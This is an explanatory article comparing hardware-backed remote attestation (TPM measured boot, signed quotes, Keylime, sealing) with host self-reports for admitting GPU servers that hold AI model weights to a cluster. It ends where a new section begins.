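# Remote attestation and self-reported host state in verifying AI servers

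## What it takes to verify a machine from a distance

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party evidence of its state that the party can check cryptographically. A self-report is a statement about a machine that ordinary software on the same machine produces, without hardware-backed evidence. Data centre operators use one or both to decide which servers may receive work. The choice matters a good deal for servers that train AI models or serve them to users, because these servers hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone who copies them can run) and often users' data.

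A server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI work, has just started up. A program on it asks to join a cluster, a group of servers that run jobs together. The request includes a short report that the software packages are current, the firewall is on, and the endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent is running. The agent is a security program that watches a running machine for signs of attack. A physical server with its firmware, operating system and software is a *host*. If the cluster accepts this host, it becomes a *node* and starts receiving jobs, data and credentials.

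The message shows only that something with access to the cluster's network sent three statements. They may well be true, since a healthy host with a working inventory tool would send exactly this message, but so would a laptop running a ten-line script. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, a blog post for engineers, observes that most organisations put a host inside their trust boundary when they first set it up and then leave it there, whatever has happened to it since.

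### The layers of the node

Chips come at the bottom. The user guide for the DGX H100, a server like the one in the example, lists eight GPUs, two 56-core Intel processors, two terabytes of memory, ten high-speed network cards and ten solid-state drives (NVIDIA, 2024).

Nearly all of these parts run firmware, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device when the power is off. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, written for a newer eight-GPU machine, lists separately versioned firmware in 21 rows, 15 for the motherboard tray and six for the tray that holds the GPUs. They cover the system BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processors), the GPUs and the switches between them, the network cards, the drives and the power supplies.

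One of the 21 rows belongs to the baseboard management controller, or BMC, a small separate computer that can manage the server even when the rest of it is switched off. On the DGX H100 it has its own network port, and if fewer than three of the six power supplies work, it is the only part of the machine still available. An administrator can use it to open a remote console or change the server's boot order. According to NVIDIA's firmware guide for the DGX B200 (2025), administrators can also install new firmware through the BMC, without going through the operating system. Commands in the operating system can do the same job, so both the BMC and the operating system can change what lies beneath the operating system.

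At start-up the BIOS loads a bootloader, a small program that finds and loads the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and every other program has to go through it to reach them. Cisco's getting-started guide for a GPU server, the UCS C880A M8, lists a typical set of software: Ubuntu Server 24.04.4, Linux kernel 6.8.0-136, NVIDIA's driver, and the CUDA toolkit that lets programs run on the GPUs. The agents run above the kernel, including the EDR agent and whatever tool wrote the report. The next layer is the containers, each of which packages a job's program with the libraries it needs. The last is the model weights, which are just data in the memory of the processors and GPUs.

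Whoever controls one of these layers can feed false data to every layer above it. For example, the inventory tool lists the installed packages by reading a file through the kernel. An intruder who has altered the kernel can make it return any bytes they choose, so the tool will write a false report even though it is working correctly. The kernel depends in the same way on the bootloader that loaded it, and the bootloader on the firmware.

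Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, turned this dependence into a rule. If the hardware is valid, a layer's integrity holds if and only if someone has checked the layers below it and control passes upward only after those checks are complete. Write Lᵢ for layer i, Iᵢ for the truth value "layer i has integrity", and Vᵢ for the check that layer i performs on the next one. Then:

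I₀ = true

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ AND Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

One false value makes every later value false, however careful the later checks are. False here means that the guarantee is lost, though the layer itself may be fine. The first line is an assumption because nothing beneath layer 0 can check it. Layer 0 is therefore a *root of trust*, a component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly. Arbaugh and colleagues assumed that the adversary does not replace the motherboard, the processor or a certain part of the BIOS. They estimated that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a personal computer of the time, so delay was not the obstacle. Their design, AEGIS, keeps a bad component from running on the local machine and replaces it with a good copy. It does not send proof of this to anyone else, and a cluster needs that proof to decide whether to admit a server.

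### What integrity covers

NIST defines *system integrity* as the quality a system has when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorized manipulation, deliberate or accidental. For the example node, this means that every layer, from the firmware and kernel to the agent and containers, is the one the operator meant to run, unaltered.

Identity is one of three other properties that are easy to confuse with it. A server can run flawless software and still belong to someone else. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Identity is also harder to establish than it looks. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* pointed out that a security chip could establish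 trust in a computer's software, but no standard method existed for establishing that the chip belonged to that computer.

Confidentiality concerns who can read the weights and the users' data. Even if every component of a host is in order, someone with a probe on the memory bus can copy the data that passes along it.

Firmware can pass an integrity check and still have vulnerabilities. The August firmware release for the DGX B300 includes security updates to the GPU tray. A server still on the previous release, 26.07.1, runs genuine, unaltered NVIDIA firmware but may have the flaws that the update addresses. Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) made the same distinction in their slides, where they asked whether a program computes a given function and, separately, whether that function is what the programmer intended.

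The server's report makes three different kinds of statement. "Packages are current" is mostly about vulnerabilities, "the firewall is on" describes a configuration, and "the EDR agent is running" describes a process at one moment. All three depend on the integrity of the kernel, which the report does not cover.

### Hash, signature, certificate, nonce

Four tools from cryptography recur in everything that follows.

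A *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they mean the same kernel, without exchanging it.

A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a private key computes over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed that message and that nobody has changed it since.

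A *certificate* is a signed statement about a public key, for example a manufacturer's statement that the matching private key is stored in one of its chips.

A *nonce* is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the machine being checked must include in what it signs, so that replaying an old answer fails.

None of these makes a self-report trustworthy by itself. The server could sign its three statements and the nonce with a key stored on its own disk, and the signature would verify. But it would show only that the signer could read the key, and an intruder in the kernel can read every file. How far a signature can be trusted depends on where the key is kept and which component computed the hashes it covers.

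### The roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9334 in January 2023. It is an informational document that names the parties in remote attestation but prescribes no protocol. The example server can illustrate each party's role.

The server is the *attester*, the party whose trustworthiness is in question. Suppose it has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements and signs them with keys that software cannot read out. The *verifier*, a service run by the cluster's operator, sends the server a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with hashes of the server's firmware, bootloader and kernel, and the server sends back the signed result as *evidence*.

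To appraise this evidence, the verifier relies on an *endorser* and on *reference value providers*. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The reference value providers supply the measurements that correct components should produce. They might be NVIDIA for the GPU firmware, the publisher of Ubuntu for the kernel, and the operator's own build team for the container images. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the hashes with the reference values, and applies its owner's policy. That policy could, for instance, refuse GPU firmware older than the August release, so that the integrity check also screens for known vulnerabilities.

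The verdict goes to the *relying party*, which acts on it. Here that is the service that issues certificates to cluster members. It applies its own policy and can reject a server that passed every check, for example because nobody in the company ordered that server. The same server may later face a second relying party. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only to a device that has gone through attestation. A developer can treat its model weights the same way.

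The verifier's verdict can reach relying parties in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets the verdict from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the server's evidence to the verifier and waits for the verdict. One reason to have a separate verifier is that evidence can be so complex that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it, according to a 2026 draft on reference values listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

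Birkholz and colleagues also divide the attester into the *target environment*, which someone wants to know about, and the *attesting environment*, which collects the facts. Each layer normally supplies the claims about the next, so read-only firmware measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel. The inventory tool in the example reverses this order, since it describes the system it depends on.

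Yet the RFC sets no minimum strength for the separation. The protections it covers range from ordinary process isolation under one operating system to hardware that resists attacks on the chip itself. An EDR agent's signed status message could count as evidence under this broad definition. The RFC defines the roles in attestation but not how much to trust a particular piece of evidence.

One organisation may also hold several roles. If the operator owns the server, runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the arrangement may work well for the operator, but a customer or outside inspector may learn little from it.

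### Four adversaries

Birkholz and colleagues define trust as a choice one party makes about a system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system that can inform that choice. Whether a proof is good enough depends on which adversaries the relying party expects to face. The rest of the discussion covers four adversaries.

*Malware with ordinary user rights* runs under a normal account, for example inside a job that installed a poisoned library. It can read and change what that account can. It cannot switch off the firewall, stop the EDR agent or alter the kernel unless it exploits a flaw to gain higher rights.

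An intruder who controls the kernel also controls the information that every program on the operating system receives from it, including the security agents. Wisehart singles out malicious kernels and drivers that arrive through the supply chain, because they bypass defences that run as ordinary programs.

An intruder in firmware sits in the BIOS, the BMC or one of the cards. Firmware runs before the operating system or alongside it, and reinstalling the operating system leaves it unchanged. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains that firmware attracts attackers because a threat below the operating system can persist and evade traditional security measures.

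*Someone with physical access* can tap the memory, swap a board, or open a chip in a laboratory. This person may be a thief, a technician, or the operator. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider must allow for the possibility that the provider is the attacker, and an inspector checking an AI developer's claims about its own cluster must do the same for the developer. In the RFC's model-protection case, the attackers trying to see the model may include the customer who bought the device. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a device on its owner's premises and refuse the same device when someone else has it.

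The four do not form a strict hierarchy. Someone who has stolen a BMC password may have no account on the operating system, and a technician who can open the server may know no passwords.

Engineers who decide which servers to admit to a cluster take one of three positions. Some think an operator can reasonably act on reports from software already running on the host, because it gives the fullest and most recent account of the host's packages, firewall and agents. Others want measured boot, in which each start-up stage hashes the next before running it and a hardware key signs the result, so that the verifier does not have to rely on the host's own report of what it started. A third group would run the sensitive work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system cannot read or alter, and attest only that area, so that the verifier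 does not have to trust the rest of the host.

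## The case for trusting what hosts report about themselves

Operators who admit servers based on self-reports argue that most hosts that endanger a network are simply out of date or badly configured, and that software on the host is well placed to detect this. They rarely claim that a host cannot lie. Network administrators developed the case for self-reports in the 2000s, mostly for office computers. Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues (2008) explained the reasoning for the IETF in *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)*, published as RFC 5209. They use *posture* to mean the configuration or status of a device's hardware and software, as far as it is relevant to an organisation's security policy.

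### One report, step by step

Suppose the cluster's operator requires the eight-GPU server to have a kernel and GPU driver no older than a given release, a firewall that closes every port except a short list, and a running EDR agent. In Sangster and colleagues' model, each requirement has its own pair of programs. A *posture collector* on the host reads the relevant facts, and a *posture validator* on the operator's assessment server checks whether they meet the requirement. A broker at each end bundles the messages so that all the pairs can share one connection.

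When the GPU server requests to join, the operator's broker looks up the policy and calls the validators for patches, firewall and EDR. Each validator returns a list of the facts it needs, and the broker sends the lists to the host in one message. The host's broker passes each list to the matching collector.

On Ubuntu, the patch collector would then query the package manager's database for the version of every installed package. It would also check which kernel version is running, because an updated kernel takes effect only after a restart. The firewall collector would read the kernel's current filtering rules. The EDR collector would check that the agent's process exists and read the agent's version and the date of its last update. Before answering, each collector checks a local privacy policy, which may forbid it to disclose certain facts.

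The host sends back its answers as *attributes*, pairs such as "firewall: running", and the validators compare them with the values in the policy. If the firewall and the EDR agent pass but the kernel is one security release behind, the patch validator returns a failure with instructions for installing the missing package, and the operator's broker combines the three results into one decision.

Sangster and colleagues describe a similar case. An employee comes back from holiday and switches on a desktop computer that lacks a recent patch. The network puts the computer in a restricted zone, where it can download the patch and do little else. Once patched, the computer requests access again, passes the check, and gets full access.

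A host can be accepted overall without passing every check. In another of their examples, a student asks for an assessment of a shared computer whose antivirus program is off. The school's policy accepts any computer that has its patches and a firewall, so the verdict is "compliant", with advice to turn the antivirus on. A cluster operator could likewise keep a node whose EDR agent is one version behind and refuse one with a vulnerable kernel.

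### From office networks to zero trust

Sangster and colleagues named three forerunners of their design that were already on the market but worked poorly together: Cisco's Network Admission Control (NAC), Microsoft's Network Access Protection (NAP), and Trusted Network Connect (TNC), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also specifies the TPM. O'Reilly's *The Purpose of Microsoft NAP* describes the Cisco and Microsoft products as virtually identical in purpose.

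NAP was one such system. Microsoft's *Network Access Protection* states that its policies could require current antivirus signatures, current operating system updates and an active firewall. According to Microsoft's *About NAP*, it checked a computer's health, restricted computers that failed, supplied the updates they needed, and continued to grant access only while a computer complied. The network could enforce these policies when it assigned an address, when a user connected from home, or when a computer connected to a wired or wireless port.

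Microsoft dropped NAP with Windows 10, but other products still make similar checks. When the IETF formed the group that later wrote RFC 5209, the security analyst Richard Bejtlich predicted in a TaoSecurity blog post, *IETF Network Endpoint Assessment Working Group*, that endpoint assessment would become one more part of configuration management, which is roughly what happened. *Zero-trust* products judge each access request individually instead of trusting everything inside the network, and device state is one of several inputs. Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, collects the operating system version and the state of the firewall and antivirus from each enrolled computer. An administrator can then have Microsoft's sign-in service turn away users whose computers fail the checks. For a few settings, such as whether the computer started with Secure Boot on, Intune can use TPM measurements,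 so one product may combine self-reports with hardware-backed evidence.

### Self-reports inside an AI cluster

Many AI clusters run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which machine runs which job. Each machine, or node, has an agent called the *kubelet*, which starts containers and reports the node's status to the cluster's central services. The status lists the processors, memory and GPUs available for work, and the versions of the kernel, operating system and container software. It also includes a few conditions, such as whether the node is ready for jobs or short of memory or disk space. The scheduler uses these reports to decide where to place jobs.

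The kubelet also renews a small record, every ten seconds by default, to show that the node is still there. If the renewals stop, the central services mark the node's state as unknown. If the renewals don't resume, they remove the node's jobs so that those can start elsewhere. The kubelet logs in with its own credential, so the central services know which node sent a status, but they can't independently check whether the status is true.

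GPU health monitoring works the same way. The manufacturer's software on the node counts the GPUs and reads their temperature, power draw and memory errors. The operator uses these readings to take a failing GPU out of service before it stalls a training job that spans hundreds of others. Self-reporting is easiest to justify here because the operator is looking for worn-out hardware, not an adversary, so a hardware signature on the temperature reading would add little.

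A job that wants to read training data from a storage service has to prove which job it is. SPIRE, the reference implementation of an open standard called SPIFFE, gives each job a short-lived credential so that nobody has to store a password in it. *Federating Trust Perimeters*, a 2026 paper on connecting such identity systems across organisations, divides SPIRE's checks into two steps. An agent on the host first proves the host's identity to a central server. When a job then asks for a credential, the agent queries the operating system, Kubernetes or the container software about how the job was scheduled, and the answer determines which identity the job receives.

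SPIRE's documentation calls both steps "attestation", which invites confusion with the procedure in RFC 9334. In July, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, opened public review of a draft by Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. The draft requires evidence rooted in hardware and gathered repeatedly while the machine runs. Spina and colleagues conclude that SPIRE's native checks do not meet these requirements because they look at platform metadata and scheduling state.

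They suggest keeping SPIRE but having it issue and renew credentials only while a separate attestation service reports that the machine passes, and limiting each credential's lifetime to two or three times the interval between attestations. With an attestation every five minutes, credentials would expire within 10 to 15 minutes. SPIFFE is meant for authentication, which works whether or not anyone has measured the host. The danger is that an operator will see the word "attestation" in a SPIRE log and believe that something has checked the kernel.

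### Honest hosts, badly maintained

The main argument for self-reports is that they will reveal most problems if the owners of unsafe machines are mostly honest people who have fallen behind. Recent breach figures partly support this.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Excluding accidents and misuse of legitimate access, 31% of the breaches with a known starting point began when an attacker exploited a software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, 2026). Abuse of stolen or guessed credentials, previously the most common starting point, accounted for 13%. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports a similar figure from a different set of cases: exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025.

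Verizon's patching figures are more direct evidence of honest neglect. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws they had, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. According to CyberScoop, Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. Organisations that take six weeks to install a fix have too much work and no reason to falsify their package lists, so a cluster that refuses unpatched nodes would catch their machines on the first day.

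Bad configuration also contributes to incidents. The Center for Internet Security's (CIS) *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) concludes from the same Verizon data that 83% of privilege escalation incidents, in which an intruder gains higher rights, involved no vulnerability exploit. CIS attributes them to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and credential abuse. It publishes configuration benchmarks, so it has an interest in this reading, and the 83% is not broken down by cause. A collector can see a misconfigured service or an account with too many rights, but the use of a stolen password looks like an ordinary login.

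The vulnerability figures have a more serious limit. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, so on average attackers use a flaw a week before its patch appears. During that week, a fully patched host is still exposed and its report is still clean. The average can hide a long tail of later attacks, which an admission check can stop, but neither Verizon's 31% nor Mandiant's 32% separates attacks before the patch from those after it. Kutscher also notes that espionage groups prefer network devices such as routers, which usually cannot run a security agent, so some of these intrusions began on machines where no collector could have been installed. The 31% is best read as an upper bound on the share of breaches that a patch check could have stopped at the point of entry.

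Three further arguments concern the reports themselves.

Self-reports contain values that a policy can use directly, such as version numbers. Because versions are ordered, one rule ("driver no older than this release") covers every later release. Hashes have no order, so a policy built on them needs a list of accepted values that grows with each update. A report can also tell an administrator what to fix, whereas a hash mismatch shows only that something differs. In *Remote Attestation Enabling Posture Assessment for Automated GRC*, Moriarty, writing as chief technology officer of CIS, acknowledges that attestation is common for firmware and harder for containers and applications. She would have the host check its own configuration against a benchmark and attest to the result, so that attestation would include posture information.

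Hosts can also update their reports at any time. Sangster and colleagues allow for reassessment on a timer, after a policy change, or when software on the host detects a change. In one of their examples, a member of a company's HR staff accidentally turns off a firewall. A monitoring program detects this and contacts the assessment server, which replies that the firewall must be turned back on for the computer to stay on the network. A measurement of the start-up sequence would have missed the change because the firewall was turned off long after start-up.

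Finally, self-reports need no special hardware. NAP ran on Windows XP and Vista computers whether or not they had a security chip. An AI cluster may combine servers of several ages and makes with machines rented from a cloud provider, and an operator can install the same collector on all of them in an afternoon. The collector adds so little overhead to each machine that even a cluster with hardware attestation has little reason to omit it.

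An operator can also check parts of a host's self-report from outside. A scan from another machine shows which ports are open, and the EDR vendor's console shows when the agent last made contact. These checks do not verify the kernel's state, but they catch careless false statements and most broken collectors.

### What RFC 5209 leaves out

Sangster and colleagues put several matters outside the scope of their model, including how a network enforces its verdict, standard protocols for repairing a failed machine, and what should trigger an assessment. They also exclude "detecting or handling lying endpoints". They write that the model works only if the network trusts the endpoint to represent its posture accurately, and they leave malware that deceives the collectors to research elsewhere, for example at the Trusted Computing Group.

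To protect the report in transit, the requirements state that the connection between host and assessment server must be able to authenticate both ends, detect any change to a message and reject replayed messages. These protections don't cover what happens before the message leaves the host. If a host has hardware that can prove its state, the same messages should also be able to carry that proof.

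The model also has a less noticed condition, which is that the network's operator must own the machines or their users must have agreed to comply with the operator's policy. A contractor who wants access to a client's network may meet this condition, but the same contractor in a coffee shop does not, because the shop has no legitimate reason to inspect the laptop. A company that runs its own AI cluster clearly meets it. An outside inspector examining an AI developer's cluster meets it only if the developer has agreed to the inspection. Even then, the inspector would be relying on the cooperation that the inspection is supposed to test.

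### Hygiene and intrusion

Bejtlich thought the whole approach addressed the wrong threat, because the real problem was the theft, corruption or loss of a business's data. In TaoSecurity's *NAC Is Fighting the Last War* (2006), he wrote that admission checks were a response to worms such as Code Red, Nimda and Blaster, which spread through flaws whose patches had been out for weeks or months. He argued that an admission check does nothing about a flaw that has no patch yet, fails when an intruder logs in with stolen credentials, and works worst against a malicious user on a fully compliant machine. He allowed that administrators might use NAC to keep compatible devices patched, but otherwise advised them not to waste their time or money.

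Microsoft describes Network Access Protection (NAP) as a way to maintain the health of computers. It says NAP "is not designed to secure a network from malicious users", and gives the example of an authorised user who uploads a malicious program from a compliant computer. Microsoft's *Protect Corporate Headquarters from Noncompliant Computers* presents NAP as one layer of defence that reduces the attack surface. Sangster and colleagues likewise say their model serves "cooperating endpoints", and they accept that a machine under the influence of malware may pass. On this view, hygiene and intrusion detection are separate aims, so a check that keeps unpatched machines off the network succeeds even if it never finds an intruder.

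The reply holds for hygiene, and the figures from 2025 are more favorable to admission checks than Bejtlich's argument was. Two decades after he wrote, exploited vulnerabilities are the most common way in. His other examples still occur, and by CIS's account of the Verizon data, 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage. In an AI cluster, it is harder to keep checking hygiene separate from detecting intruders, because admitted nodes receive jobs, data and sometimes model weights. An operator who releases weights to every node with a clean report is relying on a hygiene check to rule out intruders.

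Bejtlich also doubted that security staff would be allowed to enforce the checks, because "business realities" would stop them from refusing noncompliant devices. One reader replied that he hoped his bank and the company holding his health records disagreed. Operators of AI clusters could face the same pressure, because it is expensive to leave an eight-GPU server idle in quarantine over one missing patch.

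He had more sympathy for a proposal by another critic, Richard Stiennon, who wanted networks to drop health checks and control what each user can reach. An engineer's computer, patched or not, would then be unable even to detect the payroll server. The equivalent in an AI cluster is to give a node a network route to the weights only if its job needs them, so that an intruder gains much less from a false report by any other node.

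## The case for measured boot and signed quotes

Cutting network routes limits the damage a false report can do, but some nodes still need access to the weights, and the operator has to decide which ones. Advocates of measured boot would base that decision on the TPM's signed record of what each machine loaded at start-up. The Trusted Computing Group, which has specified the TPM for about twenty years, designed it so that a machine can start in any state, even an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. Someone else judges whether the state is acceptable.

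### One register, three stages

A TPM may be a separate chip on the motherboard or code that runs in a protected mode of the main processor. Either way, the host's software can send it a fixed set of commands but cannot reach its memory directly. Part of that memory is a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. While the machine is running, software can change the registers that record start-up in only one way, by *extending* them:

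PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the digest is the hash of whatever the machine is about to run. The || means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them, so the register depends on the new digest and all the digests before it.

Suppose the eight-GPU server starts in three stages and records all of them in one register, which begins at 0000. The hashes here are invented and have four hexadecimal characters, whereas a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

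Firmware, digest 3a7f: H(0000 || 3a7f) = b21c

Bootloader, digest 91d4: H(b21c || 91d4) = 5e08

Kernel, digest c6e2: H(5e08 || c6e2) = f47a

An operator who knows the three digests can compute f47a in advance. Suppose an intruder replaces the bootloader with one whose digest is 70b9 but leaves the firmware and kernel unchanged.

Firmware, digest 3a7f: H(0000 || 3a7f) = b21c

Bootloader, digest 70b9: H(b21c || 70b9) = d913

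Kernel, digest c6e2: H(d913 || c6e2) = 2a65

The kernel is the right one, but the final value is wrong, because each result feeds into the next calculation.

The intruder's bootloader is already running when the kernel is due to be measured, so it can try to restore the register's expected value. It would have to send a digest x for which H(d913 || x) = f47a. With four-character hashes, a laptop would find one almost at once, since there are only 65,536 possible results. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶, and nobody knows a practical way to find such an x. The bootloader could instead send the digest of the approved kernel and load a different one, but the register would still end at 2a65, because the firmware recorded the bootloader before running it. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again. Any program that extends the register with arbitrary data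 also spoils its value and has no practical way to restore it.

The arithmetic does not protect the first measurement. An intruder who controls the code that makes it can have that code send 3a7f, 91d4 and c6e2 and then load anything, and the register will reach f47a. The first measurement therefore has to come from a root of trust. *Attestation Security*, a security guide to the open-source attestation system Keylime, gives an example in which the BMC loads the firmware and ensures that it is authentic. Google (2024) puts Titan, a chip it designed, in its data centre machines, where the chip measures the boot firmware before the firmware runs.

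Osborn and Challener (2013) describe a PCR as representing a unique sequence of extend operations, assuming that the hash function is one-to-one. No function that shortens its input can be one-to-one, so other sequences with the same final value exist, but the argument holds as long as nobody can find them.

Real machines spread their measurements over several registers. According to Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, the firmware mainly uses PCRs 0 to 7, and 8 to 15 are for the operating system. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, writes in Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* that PCR 0 reflects the firmware version and PCR 4 the bootloader. An altered bootloader therefore changes PCR 4 but not PCR 0, so the operator knows where to look.

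### Tying the signing key to a chip

To rely on a register value, a remote verifier needs a signature over it and needs to know where the signing key is. The operator establishes the key's location once for each host, at enrolment.

The manufacturer gives each TPM an *endorsement key*, whose private half stays in the TPM, and issues a certificate for the public half. The certificate shows that whoever can use the private half has a genuine TPM from that maker. The endorsement key only decrypts, partly for privacy, because anyone who collected signatures made with one permanent key could track the machine across services. The TPM therefore creates a second key, the *attestation key*, for signing.

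The TPM will use the attestation key to sign a statement about its own state only if it produced the statement itself. Every such statement begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use the key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. An intruder in the kernel can therefore write "the register holds f47a" but cannot get it signed as a genuine statement.

At this point the operator has two public keys and no proof that they belong to the same chip. An intruder could send the genuine endorsement certificate of any computer with a TPM, along with an "attestation key" made in ordinary software that would sign anything. An encrypted challenge prevents this:

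1. The host sends the endorsement certificate and the public parts of both keys.
2. The enrolment service checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate. It also checks that the attestation key's description marks it as restricted and unable to leave its TPM.
3. The service picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only the endorsement key can recover it. It ties the message to a hash that identifies this particular attestation key.
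4. The TPM decrypts the message, and it releases the secret only if it holds the attestation key that the hash identifies.
5. The host sends the secret back.

A correct answer shows that the same TPM holds both keys. The intruder's software key fails at the fourth step because it is not in the TPM that can decrypt the message.

The endorsement certificate does not identify the server that contains the TPM. The Keylime project describes this as an intentional choice by the Trusted Computing Group, and by default its software does not check which server a newly enrolled TPM belongs to. The operator has to link each TPM to its server, for example with an inventory that lists the endorsement key of every server it bought. Some server makers also issue a device identity certificate that contains the serial number. Without such a link, an intruder could enrol a healthy machine's TPM under another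 machine's name, which is one way to set up a relay attack.

Most TPMs in use rely on RSA or elliptic-curve keys, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In March the TPM specification gained post-quantum algorithms for both endorsement and attestation keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

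### From nonce to verdict

According to *What does Remote Attestation buy you*, a Linux Plumbers Conference slide deck, another machine has to compare the PCRs with their expected values, because an untrustworthy operating system can't be relied on to check them.

Keylime divides the work among three main programs. An *agent* on the host collects the evidence, a *registrar* stores the keys from enrolment, and a *verifier* appraises the evidence at regular intervals. For the eight-GPU server, a round begins when the verifier sends a fresh nonce. The agent passes the nonce to the TPM, which returns a quote signed with the attestation key. The quote contains the nonce and a hash over the selected PCRs. The agent sends the quote to the verifier along with the PCR values and the *event log*, a list that the firmware and bootloader wrote as they measured each component.

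The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the PCR values produce the hash in the quote. It then replays the log by starting from 0000, extending with each digest in turn, and comparing the result with the signed value. Finally, it checks each log entry against its policy and reference values.

Suppose the server started with the intruder's bootloader. If the agent sends the true log, the replay gives 2a65 and matches the quote, but the server fails because 70b9 is not on the list of approved bootloaders. If the intruder edits the entry to 91d4, the server fails because the replay gives f47a, which does not match the quote.

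Keylime's threat model assumes an adversary who controls the network and the node's file system and memory, and therefore the agent, but not the verifier, the registrar or the components that measure and sign. Any wrong verdict counts as a successful attack, including a false failure, because many false failures could take a cluster out of service. A compromised agent can still cause a failure by withholding the quote, just as a collector can stop sending reports.

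Comparing only the final PCR values with a list is brittle, because the values depend on the order of measurements and a machine may load the same drivers in a different order at each boot. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett describes an alternative on his blog, mjg59. The verifier uses the final value only to check that the log is genuine, then judges each entry regardless of order. After a firmware update, the verifier has a few changed entries to assess instead of an unrecognisable final value.

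The log has weak points. Hurst notes on Unmitigated Risk that the hash does not cover an event's type and description. An intruder could relabel an entry and the log would still replay correctly, so a careful policy relies on the digests. Some genuine logs also fail to replay. Garrett's *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (mjg59) describes a log with an unexpected extra event, recorded by an Intel feature that checks the firmware. PCR 7 records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys the machine accepts. If the log doesn't match that register, the verifier can't confirm either fact until someone explains the mismatch.

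The last step also depends on correct reference values. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a file format for them. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* states that the company publishes values for each system's software and firmware release, but only for PCRs whose values don't vary between machines. Hurst found that most manufacturers publish none, so operators record values from machines they believe to be good, and keeping those values current across a fleet is a large job.

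A verifier can also store this evidence for later audits. Keylime normally discards it after each round, but Red Hat, the Linux company that supports Keylime, proposes to keep it, in what it calls durable attestation. Nobody can alter a stored quote without detection, because the TPM signed it. Replacing one with a copy of an earlier quote would repeat a nonce and make the TPM's timer, which each quote includes, appear to jump backwards. An auditor could then check an old record against a stricter policy, or find the first day a server started with a kernel later found to be vulnerable. The registrar still has to record correctly which attestation key belongs to which endorsement key.

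### What a pass unlocks

An attestation verdict has no effect unless the server needs something it can get only by passing. For example, the issuing service can refuse a rejected host the certificate that admits it to the cluster. If every service in the cluster requires a certificate from each client, the rejected host can reach the network but cannot use any service on it. The operator has to enforce this requirement everywhere, because a storage service that accepts connections without certificates would still serve the rejected host.

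A TPM can also protect a secret without a remote verifier, by *sealing* it. The operator has the TPM encrypt the secret, such as the key to the server's disks, with a condition like "release only if this PCR holds f47a". If the server starts with the intruder's bootloader, the PCR holds 2a65, so the TPM does not release the key and the weights on the disks stay encrypted. Someone who steals only the drives can't decrypt the weights either, because the TPM that can release the key is still in the server.

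Google seals the credential that each production machine uses to prove its identity to the others. When Google's automation starts a software update, it notifies a separate credential service of the intended versions. The service requests a sealing key from the machine's Titan chip that can decrypt data only after the machine has booted those versions, and checks that the key's policy matches the intended versions. Then it issues a new credential, encrypts it with that key, and stores it on the machine's disk.

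At the next start, the machine can decrypt its credential only if the measurements satisfy the policy. Use of the credential therefore shows that the machine booted the intended software, so nobody has to appraise a quote. Google calls this implicit attestation. A machine that booted anything else receives no work until automated repair fixes it.

A third option is a TPM-held identity key. Wisehart describes one called the LDevID. Unlike the attestation key, it can sign anything, so a server can use it in ordinary network protocols. An intruder cannot copy the key and use it from another machine, as they could with a stolen password, but an intruder on the running server can use the TPM to sign with it. For this reason, operators often seal the key to approved PCR values, so that it doesn't work if the server boots the wrong software.

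### Keeping sealed keys through updates

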